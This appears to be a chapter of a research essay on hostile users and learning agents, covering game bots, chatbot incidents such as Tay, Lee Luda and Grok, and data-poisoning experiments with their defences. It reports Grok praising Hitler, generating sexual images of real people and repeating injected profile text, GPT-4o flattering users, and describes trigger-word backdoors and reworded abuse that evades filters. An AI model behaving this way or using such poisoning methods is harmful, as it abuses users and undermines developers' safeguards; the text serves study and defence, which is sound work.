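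In 2011 Jagex banned 1.5 million RuneScape bots in one day (PC Gamer, *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*). Mod MMG writes that 95% of the bots disappeared overnight. Within a year, bot makers had adapted and the number of bots had returned to its previous level.

Jagex then moved to continuous detection and, in September 2013, introduced Bonds, a legal way to buy game money with real money, in competition with the farmers. Mod MMG reported record low levels of suspicious activity afterwards and claimed that the company could detect every bot with complete certainty. No detector with published test results is nearly that accurate, and Jagex has since issued millions of bans.

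Ban counts are a poor guide to progress because a rise can mean better detection or more bots, and a fall can mean worse detection or fewer bots. Jagex banned about 7 million accounts in 2023 and some 67,000 a week for part of 2024, a pace of 3.5 million a year. In 2025 it banned 4.29 million in Old School RuneScape and 135,000 in RuneScape. Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at over 6.2 million by early June. EVE Online's counts also include accounts that never ran a bot, because it bans every account an offender owns. Its June 2026 report lists 3,165 bans for automated play, against 2,822 for botting in its *Monthly Security Report* (2019).

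Prices are better evidence of a decline in bots. Notebookcheck reports that prices of goods bots used to gather in bulk rose by 40% to 90% in 2026, and that once-crowded farming areas stood empty. Both changes would be expected if bots had supplied much of these goods and were now gone. But the report relies on players and YouTubers, and other changes to the game could have moved prices. The decline may also be temporary, since some farmers are said to be holding accounts in reserve, and the 2011 purge seemed successful for only a few months.

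EA publishes the share of matches that at least one suspected cheater spoiled. In March 2026 it ranged from 2.3% to 3.3%. Other companies could usefully publish the same figure because, unlike a ban count, it includes suspects whom the company lacks the evidence to punish, and it should fall when cheating declines.

### What bots do to an agent's evidence

An agent that learns from game logs treats common behaviour as normal, and bots make their own behaviour common. Mod MMG noted that a bot running all day counts for as much playing time as 12 average players. If a fraction b of accounts are bots and each plays k times as long as a person, their share of the logged hours is:

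**share = bk / (1 − b + bk)**

If a bot account plays 12 times as many hours as a human account (k = 12), bots produce 11% of the hours when they make up 1% of accounts, and 39% when they make up 5%. Their share of logged events is probably higher, since Lee and colleagues found that bots do more per minute.

Bots also distort prices. If the shopkeeper from the earlier examples learned its prices from trades between players while bots were flooding the market, then after a purge like that of 2026 it would sell goods for far less than they were worth, and players would buy up its stock to resell. People can also distort prices without bots. GamesRadar+'s *Crypto traders rigged the market of classic MMO Old School RuneScape* reports that in September 2026, cryptocurrency traders hoarded a rare hat to draw buyers to a coin they had tied to the game.

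The findings on extra hours and repetition come from real logs, and those on price changes come from market reports. The harm to an agent is inferred, because none of these studies compared an agent trained on logs that include bot activity with one trained on clean logs. Harm through votes is also inferred. A farm has enough accounts to rate an agent thousands of times, but the game companies' reports only cover what farms sell, so they don't show how farms vote.

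The closest thing to a real case of a learning agent among hostile users is NGUARD, the detector itself. NetEase regularly retrains it on fresh records of players, and without that retraining its performance fell rapidly. Any bot that staff haven't caught may end up among the examples of human play and train the detector to let similar bots through. The search for small, tight groups gives NetEase a second chance to find these bots. With that search, monthly retraining and a fuller retraining every three months, performance held almost steady.

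### Bots built on AI models

The figures from Jagex and EVE Online don't separate bots that run on AI models from scripted bots, so they can't show how common the newer AI bots are. GamesRadar+'s *After report on MMO's bot problem, players bait piles of "clankers"* describes a much-discussed episode from September 2025, in which players of Old School RuneScape typed "how many" and groups of bots replied in unison. This suggests that these bots were scripted.

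A language model could give each bot its own answer and vary its routine, which would weaken detectors that rely on repetition or on similarity between accounts. Running the model would also cost money. If the bot in the invented example spent 60 cents of its daily dollar on a model, it would need seven and a half days to break even instead of three. Cheaper models would shrink that gap. The bot would still have to hand its goods to someone, so detection based on trade networks and money records should remain more effective than tests of how human the play looks.

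That advantage disappears with accounts that exist only to talk to an agent or rate it. They have no goods to pass on and leave no trail of trades, so a developer would have to find them by what they write, how they rate and when they do either.

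## Public chatbots that users turned abusive

In the best-known cases of public chatbots turning abusive, much of the offensive output came from sources such as a function that copied text on command, messages the company had collected before release, or instructions the company had written itself. News reports usually say instead that users corrupted the chatbot or taught it to be racist. The fix depends on the source, because filtering trolls' messages out of the training data doesn't help if the chatbot never trained on them.

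### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company gave it the manner of a teenage girl, aimed it at people aged 18 to 24, and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay began posting racist and sexist remarks the same day. Ingram (2016) reported that its tweets included Holocaust denial and offensive terms for a well-known female game developer. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by then, according to the AI Incident Database, an average of 100 tweets a minute, which was far too many for staff to read before they went out.

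Two days after Tay's launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had built filters, run user studies with a range of groups and stress-tested the bot, but had missed one weakness, which a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited.

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), based on a search of Tay's tweets, reported that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. Anyone could make the bot repeat a message by telling it to "repeat after me". This copying is closer to a jailbreak than to poisoning, since it need not affect the next conversation, but it did harm because Tay's replies were public.

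Users didn't dictate all of Tay's offensive replies. In an otherwise dull exchange, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's reply linked him to Hitler. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up", according to *Tay AI Chatbot*. Tay might have learned such replies from that day's users, or equally from the public data that Microsoft used to build it. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, attributes the episode to an exploit and poor testing, and links to a commentary that calls Tay "toxic before human contact" because of weak filtering of that data.

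Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a cancer and said that it loved feminism. When users mentioned the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner, one reply praised her and another insulted her. Nobody had asked Tay to repeat either statement. The contradictions fit better with a system that drew on sentences from many people, whenever it had collected them, than with one that trolls were steadily retraining. Steady retraining should have made Tay's answers drift in one direction.

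Microsoft's statements don't settle the matter. In the first, the company attributed the trouble to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Lee's post described a vulnerability, which sounds more like a flaw in one feature than a gradual change in a model. PCWorld noted that Lee did not explain how the attack worked, and that many people believed Tay added the phrases it repeated to its own vocabulary. If they were right, users could also poison the model through the repeat function. It is also unclear whether Microsoft built that function in or Tay learned to repeat phrases from users.

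*TayTweets with Trolls*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, contradicts the blog's reading. It says that Tay used people's replies to refine its model, learned from everyone indiscriminately, and so came to repeat what trolls had taught it. This matches Microsoft's description of the design, but that description can't show what happened in those 16 hours.

If Tay learned from trolls, phrases that one user planted should appear later in Microsoft's logs, in replies to people who had not asked for them, and should become more common as the day went on. Microsoft has not published an analysis of whether they do. Staff may also have written or edited some of the surviving tweets. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post suspected this after finding several almost identical replies in which Tay criticized Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Tay is therefore poor evidence of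 how fast strangers can poison a model, though it is good evidence that they can find and exploit a carelessly designed feature within hours.

A word filter on outgoing tweets would have stopped many of the dictated slurs but not "It was made up", which contains no offensive word and is vile only as an answer to that question. To catch such replies, a filter has to check each one together with the message that prompted it.

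A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online for a short time during testing. Without any provocation from trolls, it got stuck in a loop, talking to itself and a few other accounts several times a second, and filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft made the profile private (Fortune, 2016). Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, steered away from politics and religion, which made it safer but also led it to avoid harmless conversations that touched on either.

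### Why XiaoIce fared better

Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, launched in China in May 2014, had held more than ten billion conversations by August 2015, before the company released Tay. XiaoIce learned from its users on a much larger scale than anyone has shown Tay to have done, although people often contrast the two by saying that Tay learned from the public and XiaoIce did not.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, describe how it works. The system stores pairs of messages, each made up of something a person said and a reply. The first pairs came from social networks and forums. After the launch Microsoft added the bot's own conversations, and by May 2018 it had collected more than 30 billion of these pairs. A new message then goes through roughly these steps:

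1. The system rewrites the message so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "him" with a name.
2. It searches the stored pairs for similar messages and retrieves up to 400 possible replies.
3. Other parts of the system add candidates, including replies that a neural network writes from scratch.
4. A ranking model picks one that suits the conversation and XiaoIce's character.

By 2018, 70% of the bot's replies came from its own past conversations. It was learning through a shared memory, so a bad exchange stored there could in principle reach any of its 660 million users.

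The main protection is filtering message-reply pairs before they are stored. Software labels each pair by topic, mood, intent and what is known about the speakers. It keeps only pairs whose reply fits the character Microsoft designed, and removes those with inappropriate content or personal details. If XiaoIce itself gave the reply, a troll's insult is stored only as the message to be answered, so users would see hostility from the bot only if it had responded with hostility too. Staff also wrote stock replies for the bot to use in place of improper ones.

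Microsoft modelled XiaoIce's character on a selected group of users. Zhou and colleagues labelled millions of people as having a "desired" persona or not, depending on whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce an affectionate, dependable 18-year-old girl. This was an early method similar to user-level trust, although Microsoft used the labels to design a character and not to decide whose messages to keep.

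Filtering is a plausible reason why XiaoIce fared better, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other possible reasons. The paper describes the system in 2018, two years after Tay, and doesn't say how much of the filtering existed in 2016. It also doesn't compare the bot with and without the filter. At XiaoIce's scale, even an excellent filter leaves many offensive pairs in place. If one pair in a million were offensive and got through, a store of 30 billion pairs would contain 30,000 of them.

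The setting probably helped XiaoIce too. Most people talk to it in private or in a group chat, where a troll has a small audience and other trolls can't easily copy what worked. On Twitter, everyone could see which requests made Tay say something shocking. But XiaoIce was also on Weibo, a public network similar to Twitter, and users added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours of its launch. Neither privacy nor a slow start therefore fully explains the difference between the two chatbots.

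Chinese censorship is another possible explanation, since platforms there remove a lot of political speech and users can face real penalties for it. But from 2015 Microsoft also ran a version called Rinna in Japan, where speech is much freer. Censorship also created a problem for the Chinese bot, XiaoIce. In 2017 the internet company Tencent removed the bot from its messaging service QQ after users circulated replies that were considered unpatriotic.

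Zhou and colleagues, who worked for Microsoft, measured XiaoIce's success by the number of active users and the length of conversations, which averaged 23 turns. XiaoIce shows that a company can reuse billions of public conversations for years without a collapse like Tay's. But Zhou and colleagues gave no rate of offensive replies, so it's unclear how often the bot insulted someone in private.

### Lee Luda

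The South Korean company Scatter Lab released the chatbot Lee Luda, also written Iruda, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old college student and attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. Some users traded tips on drawing it into sexual conversations. Others complained that it made vulgar, racist and homophobic remarks and insulted disabled people. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

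The first problem was that users abused a character many people found lifelike. The second was separate and came mostly from the bot's data. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarizes what the country's privacy regulator found. Scatter Lab ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analyzed private chats that people submitted from the messaging service KakaoTalk. The company trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 of these people. It also stored 100 million messages from women in their twenties, and the software picked one of them to send whenever someone wrote to Luda.

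Luda's insults were therefore sentences that people had once typed to a partner or friend, who would have known whether they were joking. A troll could draw out an offensive reply by choosing the right question, without needing to teach the bot anything. Nothing in the regulator's findings suggests that conversations with Luda changed its later answers.

The same design leaked personal details. Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that Luda gave users the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used the company's app. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had not tried to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training. A filter for abusive language would not have caught a bank account number. At a hypothetical rate of one personal detail per 100,000 messages, a store of 100 million messages would contain 1,000 such details,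 and any user might receive one in reply to an innocent question.

The regulator's central objection was about consent, because the apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development" but did not tell people that a chatbot might one day send out their messages. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. In April 2021 the regulator found eight violations of the privacy law and ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, about $93,000. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the total was made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. App users also brought a class action. A Seoul court ruled on it in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

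Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in 2022 after testing it with the public. The new version wrote its own sentences instead of sending stored messages, which removed the most direct way for a stranger's words to reach a user. Such a model can still pick up prejudice from its training data and can sometimes reproduce passages from it, so Scatter Lab also had to clean the data. It added a classifier to detect abusive conversations as well. Because the company changed the model, the data and the checks together, the relaunch can't show which change helped most.

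### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traced one of the worst exchanges to a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name, which had posted a cruel remark about children who died in a flood. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that Grok's replies stopped that evening. The next day Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

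xAI's fuller explanation, posted a few days later, put more of the blame on the company. A language model on X works from a context with several parts: standing instructions from the company, earlier posts in the thread, and the user's request. In the notation used earlier, the probabilities of its replies are

**π_θ(· | instructions, thread, request)**

where θ stands for the weights. xAI said the fault was independent of the model, so θ had not changed. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to surrounding code had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours, as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. That puts the end at about 6 p.m. Eastern on 8 July, around the time when, by Czopek's account, Grok began to disown its earlier posts.

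To find the cause, xAI removed or changed parts of the instructions and looked at how the replies changed. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces the result. Three lines were responsible. One told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, another to match the tone and context of the post, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led the model to put being engaging ahead of its values and to go along with hateful posts already in the thread.

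The thread acted as a short-lived memory, so one troll's post could affect what Grok wrote to the next person in it, without any training and without that person's knowledge. The influence ended with the thread, but any troll could start a new thread until xAI removed the instructions.

The experiments make xAI's account more informative than anything Microsoft released about Tay, though xAI gave no figures and had an interest in a narrow explanation. Some of the evidence doesn't fit xAI's explanation well. In a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the historian Angus Johnston disputes that users had simply manipulated Grok. He pointed to a widely shared exchange in which Grok made the first bigoted remark and kept going while users objected. xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically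 incorrect claims. The old instructions may have made an existing tendency worse.

xAI removed the old code and reorganized the system around it. It had already promised tighter control two months earlier, after someone altered Grok's instructions without permission and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. The company said then that staff would no longer be able to change the instructions without review. It also tested each new model before connecting it to X. Neither measure caught a code change that put outdated instructions in front of a model that had passed its tests, so tests have to cover the assembled product.

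A possible case of users teaching Grok drew much less attention. In June 2025 Musk asked X users to post "divisive facts" for use in training Grok. The replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had killed millions of people, according to Czopek. If xAI trained Grok on the replies without filtering or correcting them, the falsehoods could have entered the model's weights and reached users who never saw the thread. Whether xAI did so is unknown. An open request like this lets trolls submit false claims without having to get around any safeguards.

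### Grok since then

The July incident soon affected Grok 4, which had replaced the model behind the posts of 8 July. When people asked the newly released model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the joke about "MechaHitler". Willison quotes xAI's explanation and its fix, an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching for them. The company had replaced the model but couldn't delete the public record of its failure. A bot that reads the web can pick up what people have written about its past failures, and more famous incidents leave more pages to find.

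In August 2026, ten years after Tay, users got Grok to repeat text from their own profiles under its own name. Its posts baselessly accused Elon Musk of a serious crime and called for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). As with Tay's repeat function, the attack needed only an account and a public audience. When users asked Grok for an explanation, it cited a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The term fits, since prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. But a chatbot generates an account of its own failure the same way it generates any other reply, so Grok's explanation is much weaker evidence than xAI's experiments of July 2025.

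In a more harmful episode around the start of 2026, users got Grok to undress people in photographs just by asking, and it did so in public. Bloomberg (2026) put the output at thousands of images an hour. Some of the images showed children. Masnick and Bode report that several people sued xAI over such images and that xAI sued a user in July 2026. In December, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported a suit by the state alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the company ignored warnings from staff.

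The users responsible behaved terribly, but the system was doing what they asked and would have done the same for the first person to try, so "corrupted by users" is the wrong description here. Calm replies and trolls getting bored may help with an insulting chatbot, but they would not have helped the people harmed in this case, most of whom were not in the conversation.

### Characters in commercial games

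Game studios now release characters that use a language model to generate their lines during play. In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite, an online shooter popular with children. A Google model generated his answers, and a voice model imitated the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with his family's agreement. Players soon recorded the character swearing and using a slur. Epic said it released a fix within 30 minutes.

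This was a jailbreak. Teammates could hear Vader swear, and far more people saw the clips, but the swearing did not carry over into other players' matches. A quick fix was possible because the model had not learned the behavior from players. A studio that wants this kind of character can get most of the fun from a frozen model, with much less risk.

Where Winds Meet, a Chinese martial-arts game that reached players worldwide in November 2025, lets them type freely to some of its characters and win their friendship. Players found that these characters often accepted their claims about what had happened. A player who was supposed to help a troubled character could simply say the trouble was over and win the friendship. A filter for abuse would miss this tactic, which resembles the greed play described earlier.

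The gain stayed in that player's game, and the model was the same for the next person. The mistake was letting a language model judge whether a task was complete. Ordinary game code can check whether the player has delivered the medicine or beaten the bandits, and the model can then write the character's thanks. The same division would protect the invented shopkeeper. If fixed rules set the lowest price, a clever customer can still influence what the character says but can't get it to sell at a loss.

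### Different faults under one name

Of the cases above, only Tay may have learned from hostile users, and the evidence for that is weak. The clearest public case of users' reactions changing a model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering users in 2025. That change came through ratings and did not require hostile users. The last column lists the repair each fault calls for, which is not always the one the operator made.

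| Case | Where the bad output came from | Did the bot learn it from users? | Repair that fits the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's dictated tweets | A function that repeated users' words | Not necessarily | Remove the function or check what it posts |
| Tay's other offensive replies | Data from before release, that day's users, or both | Possibly | Clean the data and hold back new material for checking |
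| Lee Luda's insults and leaks | Private messages collected before release | No sign of it | Get consent, remove personal details and stop sending out stored messages |
| Grok on 8 July 2025 | Company instructions combined with posts in the thread | No | Test instructions and model together |
| Grok 4's surname | Web pages about the earlier incident | No, though the pages stayed online | Limit what the model looks up about itself |
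| Grok in August 2026 | Text in users' profiles | No | Treat profile text as untrusted and check replies before posting |
| Grok's sexual images | Requests that the system granted | No | Refuse the requests |
| Fortnite's Darth Vader | Lines that players coaxed from a live model | No | Check lines before the character speaks them |
| Where Winds Meet | Players' false statements about the game | No | Let game code decide whether a task is complete |

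## Agents that learn by copying what users say and do

An agent that learns by imitation is trained to do what a person did in the same situation, so everything it learns comes from the public. Most of the chatbots in the last section, by contrast, had not learned their worst lines from the public. Imitation worked well in a fantasy game that Facebook's researchers opened to anyone. In laboratory tests, it made chatbots abusive once enough of their conversations were hostile.

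### How imitation works

The developer cuts each logged conversation into pairs. One half of a pair is the context c, meaning the last few turns, and the other half is the message y that the person typed next. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize

**Σ log π_θ(y_i | c, y_<i)**

As before, y_i is one word fragment and y_<i is the text before it. The total is higher when the model gives a higher probability to the person's exact words, whether or not they were kind or true. If 90 of 100 players greet a stranger and 10 insult him, a model that fits this data perfectly will insult strangers 10% of the time.

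Developers usually train only on the people's turns, since the model's own turns contain its mistakes. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) found that a model trained on people's turns scored 86.05% on a test of choosing the right reply, while one trained on the bot's turns scored 73.96%. When only people's turns are used, a troll can directly teach the bot to swear by swearing at it, but not by tricking it into swearing, because the bot's own lines are never training targets.

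Copying users works when both sides of a conversation have the same role, such as two travellers at an inn, but fails when their roles differ. A shopkeeper agent trained on customers' messages would learn to ask for swords and complain about the price. Filtering can't fix this, because the messages are what a customer should say. The developer needs examples of people playing the shopkeeper.

### A public game that trained on its players

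LIGHT, the medieval fantasy game that Shuster and colleagues studied, solves the problem of roles by giving both the person and the model a character. Someone who plays an innkeeper shows the model how an innkeeper might talk. Each game pairs one person with one model. Both get a name, a backstory and a location, and each speaks six times. After that, the player can meet someone new, switch characters or stop.

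The first models trained on about 111,000 lines of dialogue written by 1,052 paid workers. The researchers released these models in the game, collected what players said to them, retrained the models, released the new versions, and then trained a third set on everything collected so far. By the time they froze the data for the study, 13,188 people had played 41,131 games. To measure accuracy, they gave a model 20 possible replies and counted how often it chose the one a person had really written.

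| Round | Training data | Accuracy on players' dialogue | Accuracy on paid workers' dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid workers' dialogue | 81.61% | 87.12% |
| 2 | The same, plus 50,982 examples from players | 84.60% | 87.65% |
| 3 | The same, plus 180,010 more from players | 87.63% | 87.72% |

Nearly all the improvement was on players' dialogue, which is what mattered for the game. The models had learned from the paid data to talk like paid workers, who talk differently from players.

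The players' data was also cheaper, because the researchers paid only for advertisements, which cost about a fifth as much per utterance as paid work. Models trained on players' data reached 83.59% accuracy, compared with 80.63% for models trained on the same amount of paid data. Reaching 80.63% with paid data cost more than eight times as much as with players' data.

Players noticed the improvement less than these figures suggest. During the second round, the game assigned models to players at random, and the researchers recorded how often players went on to another game. Adding players' data to the training raised this rate by 1.3 ± 0.7 percentage points, from about 70%. Offering players more choices at the end of each game raised it by 3.3 points with the same model. A larger model made fewer mistakes but lowered the rate, apparently because players found it more boring.

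### What players brought into the data

The players' language was livelier and much more violent than the paid workers'. "Stab" was 8.5 times as common among players, "dagger" 6.1 times and "kills" 4.9 times. But "smiles" was also 12.9 times as common and "hug" 3.7 times, and the texting abbreviation "ur" was 93 times as common. The paid workers wrote more about farms and harvests.

The counts can't show whether a given threat or hug was part of the story or an attempt to upset someone, so none of this is evidence of trolling. A knight who threatens to stab an orc is playing the game properly, and a word filter that deleted his line would make the orcs and knights duller.

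To limit the damage from bad lines, the researchers had the live models choose replies from a fixed list vetted for offensive language. Training could change which reply a model picked, but it couldn't add a new one. A troll who typed slurs could at most make the model choose badly from the list. That can still produce a reply like Tay's "It was made up", but the risk is much smaller than if strangers supplied the sentences.

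LIGHT also scored the players. A model ranked each message a player wrote against a large set of other possible replies by how well each fitted the character and the conversation. A message in the top 100 earned four stars, one in the top 1,000 earned three, one in the top 2,000 earned two, and any other earned one. The stars counted towards badges and a public leaderboard, so the game rewarded people for staying in character and gave low scores to griefers who wanted attention.

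Higher-scoring data also produced better models when the researchers trained on equal amounts from each level. But removing the lowest-scoring data slightly reduced accuracy, from 87.06% to 86.69% without games that scored below six stars, nearly all of which were unfinished, and to 85.38% without those below nine. The models still learned something from the low-scoring players, who were also people speaking English in a fantasy game. In Meta's later work on the chatbot BlenderBot 3x, by contrast, adding all human turns lowered quality.

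The LIGHT result is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. The test used completed games in which the player had earned at least nine stars, so it measured how well a model predicts engaged players. It couldn't detect whether the model had also learned to be unpleasant. A low score also meant that a message didn't fit, not that it was abusive. An insult that suits a pirate would score well, while "hi" from a bored but friendly player might not.

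### How much hostility LIGHT faced

Players probably sent few abusive messages, although Shuster and colleagues don't say how many. They ran a safety classifier on both sides of the conversation but don't report how often it flagged a player. About 84% of games scored above the six-star minimum for a completed game, so most people were at least trying to play along.

The game also gave griefers little reward. Each player talked alone with a model, without the audience that Tay's users had, and the vetted replies contained nothing shocking to screenshot. The models changed only between rounds, long after a player had typed a message, and the average player finished about three games.

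LIGHT is therefore good evidence that an agent can improve by copying the general public when the setting discourages trolls. It doesn't show what would happen if people attacked the data on purpose. Someone would have had to play about 4,100 games to put abuse into a tenth of LIGHT's conversations, which a program could do but hardly anyone would do by hand.

### Poisoning a chatbot through its conversations

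In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested such a program. They retrained two small chatbots, each on its own recent conversations, using only the users' turns as targets, as LIGHT had. The first was built on BART, a 140-million-parameter language model. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy.

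Other chatbots played the users. Most were friendly, but in a set share of conversations an automated attacker sent abusive messages. The attacker had no access to the training and controlled only its own side of the conversation, so it could do no more than a patient ordinary user could. After retraining, the researchers sent each chatbot 1,000 polite prompts and 1,000 abusive ones and counted the toxic replies. The table gives the results for their most elaborate attack, in which a language model wrote abuse to fit the conversation.

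| Conversations containing abuse | BART, polite prompts | BART, abusive prompts | BlenderBot, polite prompts | BlenderBot, abusive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

At 1%, a polite user would hardly notice the attack, but someone who swore at the BART chatbot got a toxic reply almost one time in ten. The training formula suggests that the gap is so wide because an imitator learns what people say in each kind of context. Most friendly messages in the training data were followed by friendly replies, so the attacker's lines were a small minority there. Abusive contexts came almost entirely from the attacker's conversations, where the next line was more abuse, so the chatbot had few other replies to learn from.

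This result is a problem for public agents because ordinary people lose their tempers, as the quiz experiment and the CNN comments showed, and a poisoned agent would respond with more anger. If they then insulted the agent, its next retraining would include new abusive examples that no attacker had to write. Weeks and colleagues didn't run repeated rounds of retraining to see whether abuse builds up this way.

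The attackers could also make a chatbot abusive only when a particular word came up. When 10% of conversations contained such a trigger, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 74.8% of polite messages with the word and only 1.3% of those without it. In a game, the word might be the name of a rival guild, so the abuse would reach players the attacker disliked, while tests on ordinary messages would probably miss it. When the attacker's lines were varied, BlenderBot's toxic reply rate was 2.2% even with the trigger in 30% of conversations. The rate rose to 99.5% when the lines were more repetitive, but repetition is easier for a developer to spot.

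These figures could be too high or too low for a real service. The toxicity detector missed about a third of toxic messages in tests, so the true rates were probably higher. But the researchers acknowledge that they had no account-based defences, such as limits on how much one person can contribute, which could lower the rates. Simulated users may be blander than real ones. Attacking 30% of conversations would take a huge campaign on a popular service, but not in a new game with a few hundred players. Readers flagged 3.5% of the comments in the CNN study, so a rate between 1% and 10% is plausible without any organized attack.

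Weeks and colleagues cite Tay as a real case of this kind of poisoning, but their own experiment is better evidence of the danger.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

The obvious defence is to find the abusive messages and delete them before training. Weeks and colleagues tried this with their own toxicity classifier and with Perspective, a moderation tool from Google. They also tried applying their classifier to both the training data and the chatbot's replies. A fourth method, ATCON, kept the abusive examples but labelled them as toxic, so that the developer could request clean replies from the trained model.

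They then let the attacker adapt. Without seeing the defender's filter, it reworded its abuse until a publicly available classifier no longer flagged it. The table gives the share of replies to abusive prompts that were toxic when 30% of conversations contained abuse.

| Defence | BART, ordinary abuse | BART, reworded abuse | BlenderBot, ordinary abuse | BlenderBot, reworded abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
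| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 40.1% | 33.8% |
| Own filter before training | 5.9% | 36.7% | 2.2% | 15.8% |
| Perspective before training | 10.9% | 31.0% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Own filter on training data and replies | 5.4% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| ATCON | 6.6% | 33.5% | 2.1% | 16.4% |

All the defences worked fairly well against ordinary abuse. The test was easy for the researchers' own filter because it had trained on language similar to the attacker's. When they trained a filter only on insults, it caught 70% of abusive messages in the BART chatbot's data, down from about 97%. Perspective caught only 17.3% at its recommended setting, so the researchers used a much stricter one.

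Rewording undid most of the benefit for the BART chatbot. Checking the replies as well as the training data worked best there, cutting toxic replies to polite prompts from 18.7% with no defence to 1.7%. At that rate, a service that answered a million polite messages would still send 17,000 toxic replies.

A griefer doesn't need special software to do this. Players have always found and shared spellings and euphemisms that get past chat filters. A developer who tests a filter only on last year's insults will get results like those in the "ordinary abuse" columns, but should expect results closer to the other columns in live chat.

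### Replacing abuse instead of deleting it

A partly overlapping group at Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at San Antonio built a stronger defence. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, start from the assumption that any filter will miss a lot. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model with safety training reads each example and judges whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. If not, the system flags the example.
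2. The system keeps the context of each flagged example but swaps the abusive reply for a harmless one, either a stock apology or a considerate answer that fits the conversation. The chatbot then trains on the corrected data.
3. A round of preference tuning teaches the chatbot to favour the harmless reply over the abusive one.

For a context x with abusive reply t and replacement h, the third step maximizes

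**log σ( β log [π(h | x) / π_ref(h | x)] − β log [π(t | x) / π_ref(t | x)] )**

where π is the chatbot in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from the end of step 2, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result grows as the harmless reply becomes more likely than it was in the frozen copy and the abusive one less likely. A smaller β lets the chatbot move further from that copy. Imitation only tells a model what to say, whereas this step also tells it what not to say, and the lesson can carry over to abuse that the filter missed.

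The researchers tested each step on Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, with abuse making up 30% of the training examples.

| Training | Toxic replies to abusive prompts |
|---|---|
| Clean data only | 8.8% |
| Abusive data, no defence | 50.8% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 28.2% |
| Flagged examples replaced with fitting answers | 7.1% |
| Replacement and preference tuning | 1.2% |

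Deletion did badly even though the filter caught about 86% of the abusive examples in tests. At that rate, roughly 1,700 of the 12,000 remained, or 6% of the training data, and the results of Weeks and colleagues show that a few per cent can do much harm. Replacement did better because the model also saw thousands of examples of someone answering abuse calmly.

The group then reran the earlier attacks on the BART chatbot, using the reworded abuse. With no defence, 54.8% of replies to abusive prompts were toxic. The double filter lowered this to 18.1%, and Optimus to 0.6%. For messages containing a trigger word, the rates were 62.2%, 15.6% and 0.04%.

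That attacker had adapted to ordinary filters but not to Optimus. Cheruvu and colleagues also tested Optimus against attacks designed for it, in which the attacker knew exactly which model did the flagging or wrote the replacements. The most effective one corrupted some of the replacements and left a rate of 17.3%, compared with 50.1% undefended and 13.1% for clean training on that set of prompts.

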